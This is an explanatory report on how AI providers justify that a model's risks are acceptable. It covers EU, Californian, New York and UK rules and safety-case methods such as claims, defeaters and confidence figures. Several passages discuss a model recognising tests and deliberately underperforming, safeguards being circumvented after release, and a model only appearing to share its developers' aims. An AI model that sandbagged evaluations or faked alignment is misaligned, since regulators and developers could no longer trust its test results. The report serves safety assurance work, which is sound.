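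*Article 55* of the Act, republished online by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Article 55 has no counterpart to Article 9's "acceptable", so it does not say when a provider has reduced risk enough.

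The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Any provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta, for example, declined to sign the Code in July 2025. A company in that position has to make the whole argument itself, including what counts as adequate, whereas a signatory can start from the Code's commitments.

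Even for a signatory, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A signatory's case therefore argues both that the company kept the Code's commitments and that doing so satisfied Article 55 for the model in question. Companies will probably concentrate on the first argument, because the Commission helped create the Code and would find it awkward to fault a provider that had followed it faithfully.

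### Where the Code of Practice requires reasons

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to revise the threshold.

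A signatory starts with a Framework, the company-wide document that sets out how it manages these risks. Much of the Framework is a "high-level description" of processes, but Measure 1.1 also requires "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria", including the tiers into which the company divides each risk. A tier is a measurable level of capability. For biological weapons, one tier might be the ability to guide a person with basic laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. The company has to explain why it set the tier at that level and what safeguards it would need once a model reached it.

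The same measure requires reasons for two further choices:

- The company must justify its "trigger points", the moments during development at which it runs lighter tests, such as each time it has used a certain amount of additional computing power.
- It must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far, and support the estimate with its assumptions and uncertainties.

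The forecast is unusual among legal documentation duties because events will later show whether it was right. A company that repeatedly forecast that it was two years from a tier, then reached it in six months, would face questions about its forecasts.

Measure 1.3 requires a company that revises its Framework to record "how and why" in a changelog. This makes it harder to relax a limit quietly, though a company could still give a weak reason.

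Under Measure 4.1, the company must decide whether a particular model's risks are acceptable by comparing each one with the criteria it set earlier, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It must also justify how this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance when a launch date approaches.

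This is a real constraint on timing, and a much weaker one on substance. The Code does not supply a maximum probability of catastrophe, a method for choosing one, or a test of when a justification is good enough. Two companies could set very different limits for the same risk and both write something under the heading "justification". (A later section takes up the criticism that the Code lets companies leave the value judgements behind such limits undisclosed.)

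Most of the argument about a single model belongs in its Model Report, which the signatory prepares for the AI Office before placing the model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, to name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and to describe how it decided to proceed. No other provision in current AI law comes as close to requiring a compliance case. The list of conditions resembles the expiry condition in the chatbot case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, because it commits the company in advance to what would invalidate its justification.

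Other parts of the Model Report are plainer records. For example, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Measure 7.1 requires a specification of how the company intends the model to operate. The AI Office needs to know this before judging whether the tests covered the right failures.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must revise the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as one of the listed conditions coming true or the signatory giving the model new tools that make it more capable. If the signatory is making the change itself, it must finish the revision before it releases the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The rule's weakness is that the signatory usually decides whether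 its own justification has been materially undermined. The six-month requirement helps because it does not depend on that decision.

Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod gives a reason to ask who inside the company writes and approves this documentation, a question Commitment 8 addresses. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from the Commission department that contains the AI Office, lists four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The signatory must describe in its Framework who holds each one. A company could meet this requirement on paper while its assurance staff report to the people who want the model released, so the description is worth comparing with the organisation chart.

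### What the AI Office can do with a poor argument

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its three powers as an escalating sequence. To see how they might work, suppose a Model Report concludes that a model will not help anyone build a weapon, based on evidence that it refused such requests in English. The test results are accurate, but they do not support a conclusion about every language.

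Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs, so it could ask whether anyone had tested other languages. The request must mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but none of these words clearly describes a weak inference from true results. The report would be misleading if the provider had left out a failed test in Welsh, but it is only unconvincing if the provider never tested in Welsh.

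*Article 92* allows the AI Office to run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API (a software connection to the model) or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts. In the example, the experts could put the requests to the model in other languages. The provider therefore has to assume that somebody may try to reproduce the evidence in its Model Report.

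The last step is *Article 93*, under which the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has "given rise to serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The general clause on requesting compliance measures mentions Articles 53 and 54 (on representatives for providers outside the EU) but, oddly, not Article 55, which contains the duties about systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a model before it can insist on better safeguards, even when the Model Report is obviously weak. It can have the model restricted without first finding a serious concern, but it would need to show that such a drastic step was "necessary and appropriate".

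Article 101 also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough for a fine, providers have a practical reason to write a careful case. A provider that misjudged a risk could defend itself with the reasoning it recorded at the time. The case could also be used against the provider if it showed that staff had seen the problem and released the model anyway.

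Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects them to have already drafted their documentation, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with all three of its chapters. He also says the requests were more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. His account is useful first-hand testimony, but his firm represents model providers before the regulator and sells help with answering such requests. The requests show only that the AI Office is collecting documents, and it may be some time before outsiders learn how critically its staff read them.

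A Model Report that runs to hundreds of pages takes specialists weeks to check properly. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the Safety and Security chapter praised the AI Office's existing staff but thought there were too few of them. They called for 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. Kelly's warning that safety regimes fail to train challengers applies here too. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblower reports may be the easiest way to find out that a justification left out something important.

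### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It relies more on publication than on a regulator's judgement. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outsiders in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

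Nearly everything SB 53 requires is description. A developer must disclose its threshold for a dangerous capability but does not have to defend it. It must justify redactions, and must publish a justification for any material change to its framework within 30 days. So a company could set a lax threshold in its original framework without giving a reason, and if it later changed the threshold, it would only then have to explain the change publicly.

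The law does impose some enforceable duties. A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like Article 91, these provisions are better suited to catching false statements and broken commitments than weak arguments, which the legislature seems to have expected journalists, researchers and competitors to criticize. The later section on audits discusses how far anyone can verify the disclosures.

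Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. The stricter bill they had passed that June would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have shown that it complied without arguing that its risk was reasonable. The agreed version replaced this prohibition with duties to publish a framework and report incidents, starting on 1 January 2027 and overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator. Either state may have amended its law since, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on these terms.

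One document can serve more than one of these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company that writes the justifications the Code requires will have covered most of what SB 53 requires it to describe. But a framework written only for SB 53 could leave out the justifications that the AI Office is entitled to see.

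### The UK has no such duty yet

Britain invented much of the safety case tradition, but no British law requires a safety case for advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with the companies. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised this arrangement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when its own assessment differs from the government's.

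Filling those two gaps would require something very like a compliance case and an outside body to review it. The committee also lists missing definitions of acceptable harm, and this gap probably has to be filled first. An outside reviewer can check whether a company's evidence supports its claim without such a definition, but needs one to decide whether the model is safe enough.

Under the EU's Code, each company chooses and justifies its own acceptance criteria, but the MPs' committee thinks decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That would be a goal-based rule, so the government would have to decide how a developer could show that it had met the goal. These are only proposals for now, because the committee can't make law.

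The table sets out what each regime requires as of December 2026.

| Rule | What the provider must write | Are reasons required? | Who reads it | What happens if the reasons are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 11 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A technical file on a high-risk system | Yes for design choices, trade-offs and metrics; by implication for acceptable risk | Often only the provider's staff before sale; a notified body for some systems; national authorities later | A notified body can refuse a certificate; an authority can order corrections |
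| AI Act, Article 6 (same dates) | An assessment that a listed system is not high-risk | By implication | A national authority, on request | The authority can treat the system as high-risk and require full compliance |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary | Mostly no, unless the provider relies on its own means of compliance | The AI Office, companies that build on the model and, for the summary, the public | The Commission can request compliance measures or impose fines |
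| AI Act, Article 55, through the Code | A Framework and a Model Report | Yes, explicitly | The AI Office; the public sees summaries where necessary | The AI Office can ask questions and test the model; the Commission can then request safeguards, restrict the model or impose fines |
| California, SB 53 | A framework, transparency reports and risk summaries | Only for changes to the framework and for redactions | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Public criticism; penalties cover false statements and broken commitments |
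| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A framework and incident reports | Largely as in California | The public and a new state office | Largely as in California |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to advanced models | No | The AI Security Institute, if a company cooperates | The Institute has no power to stop a release |

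## How is the argument built, and how is the evidence weighed?

A Model Report has to explain why a model's risks are acceptable. Safety engineers use established methods for setting out such explanations, and several research groups have adapted these methods for AI.

Suppose a hypothetical provider wants to offer a mid-sized language model to the public through its website. The provider has set a limit on how much the model may contribute to cyberattacks. When people with basic technical skills use the model to attempt an attack that normally takes a trained professional, no more than 5% of their attempts may succeed. (The next section discusses how a provider could justify a limit like this.) The provider wants to claim that the model stays within this limit.

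### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, and a compliance case can use the same ones:

- The *objective* is the requirement that the provider has to show it has met, which in this example is the 5% limit. An objective can also be a comparison, for instance that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.
- The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the case holds. It covers the version of the model, its safeguards, who can use it, how long the case lasts and which changes would require a new one. The provider's case covers one version, on its own website, with its filters switched on, for a year.
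- The *evidence* can include expert judgements as well as test results and records.
- The *arguments* connect the evidence to the objective.

A reviewer has to check that the smaller claims in the argument, if true, would establish the objective. The reviewer also has to check that the evidence supports each of those claims, for instance by rerunning a few of the tests. Both checks are needed because a case can pass either one and fail the other.

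In 2024, Clymer and others sorted the arguments into four types: the model is unable to cause serious harm, safeguards prevent it from doing so, it reliably behaves well, or other AI systems assess it as safe. Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on inability, but thought this argument would stop working as models became more capable. The provider in the example relies partly on inability and partly on safeguards.

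### Two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six kinds of element, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has three. GSN is well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in it. CAE is simpler to read, which is why *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to set out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Their template is the closest published model for the example here.

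| Part of the example | Name in GSN | Name in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays within the 5% limit | Goal | Claim |
| Divide this claim into four smaller ones | Strategy | Argument |
| The four smaller claims are enough to establish the main one | Assumption or justification | Side-claim |
| The model is available only on the provider's website | Context | No separate name, so the writer puts it into a claim |
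| The report on 60 simulated attacks | Solution | Evidence |

The word "argument" can cause confusion because in CAE it means a single link between a claim and whatever supports it, while Buhl and colleagues follow GSN usage and apply it to the whole hierarchy of claims.

Neither notation prevents a bad argument, but a diagram lets a reviewer point to the exact link they doubt, which is difficult with 200 pages of prose.

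### Splitting the claim

No single test can show that the model stays within the limit, so the provider breaks the claim into parts that it can investigate separately. CAE calls this *decomposition*. The provider chooses four sub-claims:

- Coverage: the attack scenarios it examined include the main ways to misuse the model.
- Testing: if the model could carry out these attacks, the tests would have revealed it.
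- Safeguards: the model's filters and refusals stop users from getting help with the parts of an attack that it can do.
- Realism: people will use the model under conditions like those in the tests.

These sub-claims look sensible, but the provider still has to explain why they are enough to support the overall claim. Suppose it examined five methods of attack, and a user has a 4% chance of success with each, which is under the limit. Every sub-claim could be true, but a user who tries all five methods on the same target has about an 18% chance of getting in (1 − 0.96⁵, if the methods succeed or fail independently). The provider missed this because it never justified inferring the overall claim from the sub-claims.

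In CAE, the writer states this justification as a side-claim, such as "if these four claims hold, the model stays within the limit, including when a user combines methods". The provider has to support the side-claim like any other, perhaps by testing combinations. Goemans and colleagues include a side-claim wherever their template splits a claim. At the level above cyberattacks, where a full case would also cover biological weapons and loss of control, the side-claim is that the developer has found all the major kinds of risk and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

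A split can also be complete without helping much. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. This covers every possible attack by definition, so the side-claim needs no evidence. But the "novel" category contains all the attacks that nobody can list or test in advance, and the developer can only promise to watch for them.

The other common step is *substitution*, which replaces a claim about the world with a similar claim that is easier to test. Goemans and colleagues start with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for security flaws in a power or water system. They replace it with a set of "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To decide which scores matter, they would have amateurs and trainee security workers attempt the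 same exercises using only internet search. If amateurs who use the model still score below the trainees, the developer infers that the model would not raise an amateur to a trainee's level in a real attack. This inference also depends on a side-claim, that people who do badly at the exercises would do badly at real attacks.

### Reasons the case might be wrong

A *defeater* is a specific reason why part of a case might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types by what they challenge. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a police report that an amateur used the model to break into a bank. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim.

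The table sets out the provider's evidence, the main defeaters and its answers to them. All the details are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Provider's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Outside experts reviewed the list of attackers, methods and targets | Some methods of attack are secret | It asked the national cybersecurity agency what was missing |
| Testing | With its filters off, the model completed none of 60 simulated attacks | The testers prompted the model badly | They gave it tools, trained it on solved examples and stopped only when its scores levelled off |
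| Testing | The same 60 attacks | The model recognised the tests and held back | Training it on solved examples produced no sudden jump in its scores |
| Safeguards | Specialists spent 200 hours trying to get past the filters and obtained nothing useful | Somebody finds a way past them after release | Staff monitor use, close accounts and repair the filters |
| Realism | The simulated networks ran common business software | The tasks were unlike real attacks | It repeated ten of the attacks on a copy of a real company's network, with staff defending it |

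Weak prompting is an undermining defeater, and the provider answers it fairly well. Goemans and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which testers keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement. They also acknowledge that a government with a private collection of security flaws could train a model better than any tester. This matters less to the provider in the example, because people who use a website cannot retrain the model. It would matter a great deal if the company published the model for download.

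The possibility that the model recognised the tests also weakens the evidence, and it is harder to answer. Goemans and colleagues considered deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of 2024, but a provider writing a case now could not assume this. They propose training the model on correct solutions, since a model that was hiding an ability should then find it hard to keep failing. They also note that a model may be unable to follow the testers' solutions yet able to succeed by a method the testers did not think of, so the check reduces the doubt but does not remove it.

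The objection that the tasks were unlike real attacks is an undercutting defeater. The model may really have failed all 60 tasks, but this is weaker evidence about real attacks, because testers choose the target and decide what counts as success, whereas a criminal can pick the weakest of a thousand companies. The provider's ten extra attacks weaken the objection a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tougher tests of offensive cyber ability as a priority, which suggests that realistic tests are still scarce.

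A company can also choose tasks that the model does badly at. When the aim is to show that a model *cannot* do something, a very difficult test helps the company because the model is likely to fail it, even though difficult tests usually seem rigorous. Barrett and colleagues include this problem in a checklist of defeaters for developers. In their example, the developer notices that its first task was particularly hard and replaces it with an easier one.

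The checklist also covers circular reasoning, words that change meaning between claims, and attacks by insiders. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers further ideas, drawn from publicly available cases. Lists are not enough, though, because people who write a case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the writers search for defeaters first, and that the case is then attacked by colleagues who did not work on it and finally by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where a defence lawyer can be partisan because a prosecutor argues the other side. They also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

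### What happens to an unanswered doubt?

Barrett and colleagues follow a method that *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced, in which the writers record each defeater, or doubt about a claim, and how they dealt with it as part of the case. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported. If the provider had not yet investigated whether its model recognised the tests, it could not claim that the model stays within the limit, however good its filters were.

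The provider can resolve a defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, by conceding the point and changing the model or the argument, or, if the remaining doubt is minor, by openly accepting it as a residual risk. The last option is the easiest to abuse, since a company under pressure could call any doubt minor. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater that states the reasoning behind it, the assumptions the writers made in judging it, and how badly it could damage the case. The paper describes this record as especially important when the writers dismiss a defeater. For the doubt about recognising tests, the provider would record its assumption that training on correct solutions exposes hidden abilities. If researchers later showed this assumption to be false, a reviewer would know which part of the case to reopen.

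Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should make a provider more confident than it was before anyone raised the objection, or only restore its earlier confidence. Greater confidence seems right when the objection had a real chance of succeeding, since the claim has then survived a serious test. But adding confidence for every answered objection would also give writers a reason to fill a case with feeble ones that they can easily answer.

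### What 60 failures can show

The model failed all 60 simulated attacks, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts and the trials are independent, the probability that it fails all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 60 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 4.9%, just below the provider's 5% limit.

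This bound applies only to tasks like the 60 in the test. It does not cover attack methods the provider left out, and it would be meaningless if the model had deliberately underperformed. More trials would not fix either problem. A run of 299 failures would lower the bound to 1%, but still only for tasks like those tested.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers had the model attempt each of six tasks ten times. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, so repeated attempts add less information than independent trials would. If repeated attempts always gave the same result, the provider would have only six independent trials, and the upper bound would be 39%.

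A success rate per attempt can also be misleading when attempts are easy to repeat. At a rate of 4.9%, somebody who made 20 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

It also helps to ask how confident people were before they saw the evidence. Suppose the provider was already 85% sure that its model could not carry out the attacks, because a similar earlier model could not, and the tests raised this to 90%. Most of the confidence came from the earlier model. Barrett and colleagues describe one measure that subtracts the first figure from the second, which credits the tests with five percentage points, and another that takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two.

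They also give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two results, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence in the claim. It is large when the second result is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The provider, now 90% confident, could rerun its own tests or pay an outside team to design different ones. Suppose a model without the capability would fail either set 98% of the time. A model that has the capability but failed the first tests would fail the same tests again 95% of the time, and the outside team's tests only 30% of the time. If the model fails again, the rerun raises the provider's confidence from 90% to 90.3%, while the outside team's tests raise it to 96.7%. These inputs are invented, but they show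 why ten similar tests can provide weaker evidence than two different ones.

### Does a confidence figure help?

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider's staff discuss all this and settle on a confidence of 0.90 in coverage, 0.90 in testing, 0.95 in safeguards and 0.95 in realism. If the four sub-claims are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is the product, 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.73. Many people would find that uncomfortably low, even though each claim looks solid on its own.

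If nobody knows how the sub-claims depend on one another, the staff can only give a range. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so they add up to 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30 and leave 0.70. In the best case the smaller doubts all fall within the largest one and leave 0.90. (Barrett and colleagues say that adding the doubts is exact when they are independent, but it is exact only when no two can occur together. The result is a safe minimum either way.)

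The doubts in the example probably overlap. A model that recognises tests might hold back during the simulated attacks, behave well while specialists probe its filters, and act differently with real users. The claims about testing, safeguards and realism would then all fail together. This kind of overlap raises the combined figure towards 0.90, but few people would find that reassuring when one mistake could bring down most of the case.

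The range also leaves out the side-claim that the four sub-claims are enough. If the staff are 90% sure of that, the product falls to 0.66 and the minimum to 0.60.

The 0.73 figure measures confidence that all the provider's reasons hold. If those reasons would be sufficient to establish the conclusion, 0.73 is the minimum confidence in it. Confidence can be higher because the conclusion may be true even if one of the reasons fails. For example, the model may lack a dangerous capability even if the tests were too weak to reveal it. The figure therefore does not mean that the model has a 27% chance of exceeding the limit.

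Barrett and colleagues tested two ways of calculating overall confidence on a small argument that a company could switch off its model within a week of a new kind of attack. The argument had seven components, including three items of evidence to which they gave illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying the confidences for all seven components gave 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, and a full case would have many more than seven. They doubt that anyone could achieve this for claims about future events, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product.

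The method also gives a thorough case a lower score than a sketchy one, because each extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow users to adjust the result by hand to make up for this. But a company can then adjust the figure until it likes the answer, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

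It is also unclear where the initial figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of the small language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely each defeater in the template by Goemans and colleagues was to hold. The panel put the probability between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters. Its answers varied little over ten runs, so the procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model could easily all make the same mistake. The panel had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, but judging defeaters is a different kind of problem.

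Most people who work on safety cases are sceptical of confidence figures. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed them negatively and only one viewed them positively. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined the proposed methods for calculating them and found that some gave implausible results. Even Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values mean little and recommend using the figures for comparison, for example to decide which weak point to work on next. Goemans and colleagues avoided numbers in their top-level claim because they thought linking test results to a numerical risk would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

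The figures are probably worth calculating inside a company, since staff who disagree about whether testing deserves 0.90 or 0.60 have found something to investigate. They could do harm if a regulator set a pass mark, because a provider that scored 0.68 when it needed 0.70 would find it much easier to revise an estimate than to run another test.

### Templates for common problems

Writing each case from scratch takes a long time, so researchers have started to publish reusable parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides them for self-driving vehicles and influenced Goemans and colleagues. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a much broader set in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses. Writers often claim that a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe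 the baseline is. They are inconsistent about whether their evidence is recent, independent and reproducible. At most about a tenth of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues want every case to state its thresholds or comparisons, its standards for evidence, and the events that would require a new check.

They then describe four patterns, each of which combines suitable claims, arguments and evidence for a common problem:

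- In the discovery pattern, testers keep finding new capabilities and risks, so the developer has to explain each one and show that its remedy worked.
- In the marginal-risk pattern, nobody knows the right answers, so the developer argues that the system is no worse than the process it replaces.
- In the continuous-evolution pattern, the developer keeps changing the system and compares each version with the last.
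- In the threshold pattern, the developer has to meet one or more numerical limits and explain which takes priority if they conflict.

The cyberattack example fits the threshold pattern, and the provider would also need the continuous-evolution pattern when it updated the model.

Lee and colleagues also catalogue types of argument, and one of them is essentially a two-line compliance case: the system follows the company's safety framework, and "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". A developer has to justify the second line separately, as the first section explained, but could easily copy it from a template without doing so.

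The marginal-risk pattern was tried on a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. Bids have no correct scores, so the test compared how consistent the reviewers were. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. Using a preset margin of 5%, the new process was judged no worse.

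The pattern makes this argument easy to check, and the argument has problems. If the margin applies to the difference between the pairs, the human and the AI could be more than twice as inconsistent as two humans and still pass. Lee and colleagues are unclear about this, giving the difference as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. Agreement is also weak evidence of fairness, since an AI that shared its human colleague's prejudices would agree with that colleague more often. They measured fairness as well, but the figures in their main argument concern consistency. They did not defend using two humans as the standard of comparison, saying that procurement policy already accepts them.

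Templates can show a writer which questions to answer, but they do not ensure good answers. They could also encourage the mechanical case-writing that Haddon-Cave criticised.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases start too late, and they also criticise how researchers construct the argument. One of their examples comes from the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. Its diagram lists three pieces of evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks: monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The diagram includes no argument for why these would be enough to prevent serious harm.

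This criticism is fair, and Barrett and colleagues had already shown how much the missing argument has to cover. In their hypothetical example, the company detects a new kind of attack within one day, revises its case within five and takes the system offline within one more. The company argues that no new kind of attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so an attack using AI will not either. The objections are obvious once this argument is written down. Intruders sometimes go unnoticed for months, there may be delays between the steps, and past attackers did not have the AI system. A diagram that attaches the evidence directly to the claim has no obvious place for these doubts.

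Feakins and colleagues also object that researchers skip much of the work that a safety argument normally reports. An engineer first lists the events that could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. The company then removes each hazard or, if it can't, reduces the risk. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains. All four sub-claims in the cyberattack example concern the finished model. Under established practice, the provider would also record whether it had considered leaving hacking material out of the training data, why it decided as it did, and who accepted the remaining risk.

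Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want with an outline in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the outline lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on AI safety, so the outline demonstrates a layout but does not test whether the method works for a particular model. Feakins and colleagues expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for such unpredictable systems, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazards a frontier AI developer should include.

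## How can a provider justify which risks it examined and how much risk it accepted?

Before it ran any tests, the provider in the last section had to choose which risks to examine and how much risk to accept. It set the limit at 5% of attempted cyberattacks succeeding. Test results can't show whether either choice was right. Sixty failed attacks are not evidence about a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a success rate just under 5% is reassuring only if 5% was a sensible limit.

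### Building the list of risks

Most providers work from a fixed list. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, signatories always assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people) and look for others. A fixed list is easy to check and covers the dangers experts already worry about, but a provider that relies on one still has to explain why it left other risks out.

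Few providers justify these choices well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that nine monitor between two and four kinds of risk. Most don't explain why they excluded the rest. OpenAI and Meta publish conditions that a risk must meet to be included, such as being plausible, severe and measurable, but not which condition each excluded risk failed. Requiring a risk to be measurable could also exclude a danger merely because nobody has worked out how to measure it. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating models because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That is a reason to think the size of these risks is unknown, not that they are small.

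A provider can also search its own system methodically. Engineers at chemical plants take each pipe and vessel in turn and apply a set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to what should happen there. They ask, for example, what would happen if no coolant flowed, or if it flowed backwards. The maker of the applicant-screening software could apply "no" to the part that reads CVs and ask what happens if it extracts no text. Everyone who uploaded a scanned page would get the lowest score, a failure that a general list of AI dangers is unlikely to include. The method needs a description of each part and its job, so it suits screening software much better than a general-purpose model.

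For a general-purpose model, the provider can start from a disaster and work backwards through the steps that would lead to it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI publish anything concrete of this kind. Meta names the outcomes it wants to prevent and describes scenarios that could produce each one, and xAI sets out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Working backwards helps a provider find the steps where a model would make the most difference, but it doesn't help identify disasters the provider hasn't already thought of.

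Outside experts may know of dangers that the provider's staff have never encountered. Their agreement with the provider's list of risks is weak evidence if the provider picked them and showed them a finished list to approve. It is better to have them write their own list first and then compare the two.

Incident data show what has already gone wrong. The screening company could read complaints about earlier versions of its product and reports about its competitors' products. These records are a good check on a brainstormed list of risks, but they can't include harm from a capability that no earlier model had.

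Finally, testers can explore the model without any list and follow up whatever surprises them. None of the 12 companies commits to doing this to find new kinds of risk. OpenAI came close in an earlier version of its framework, which set up a permanent team effort to find new categories and described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

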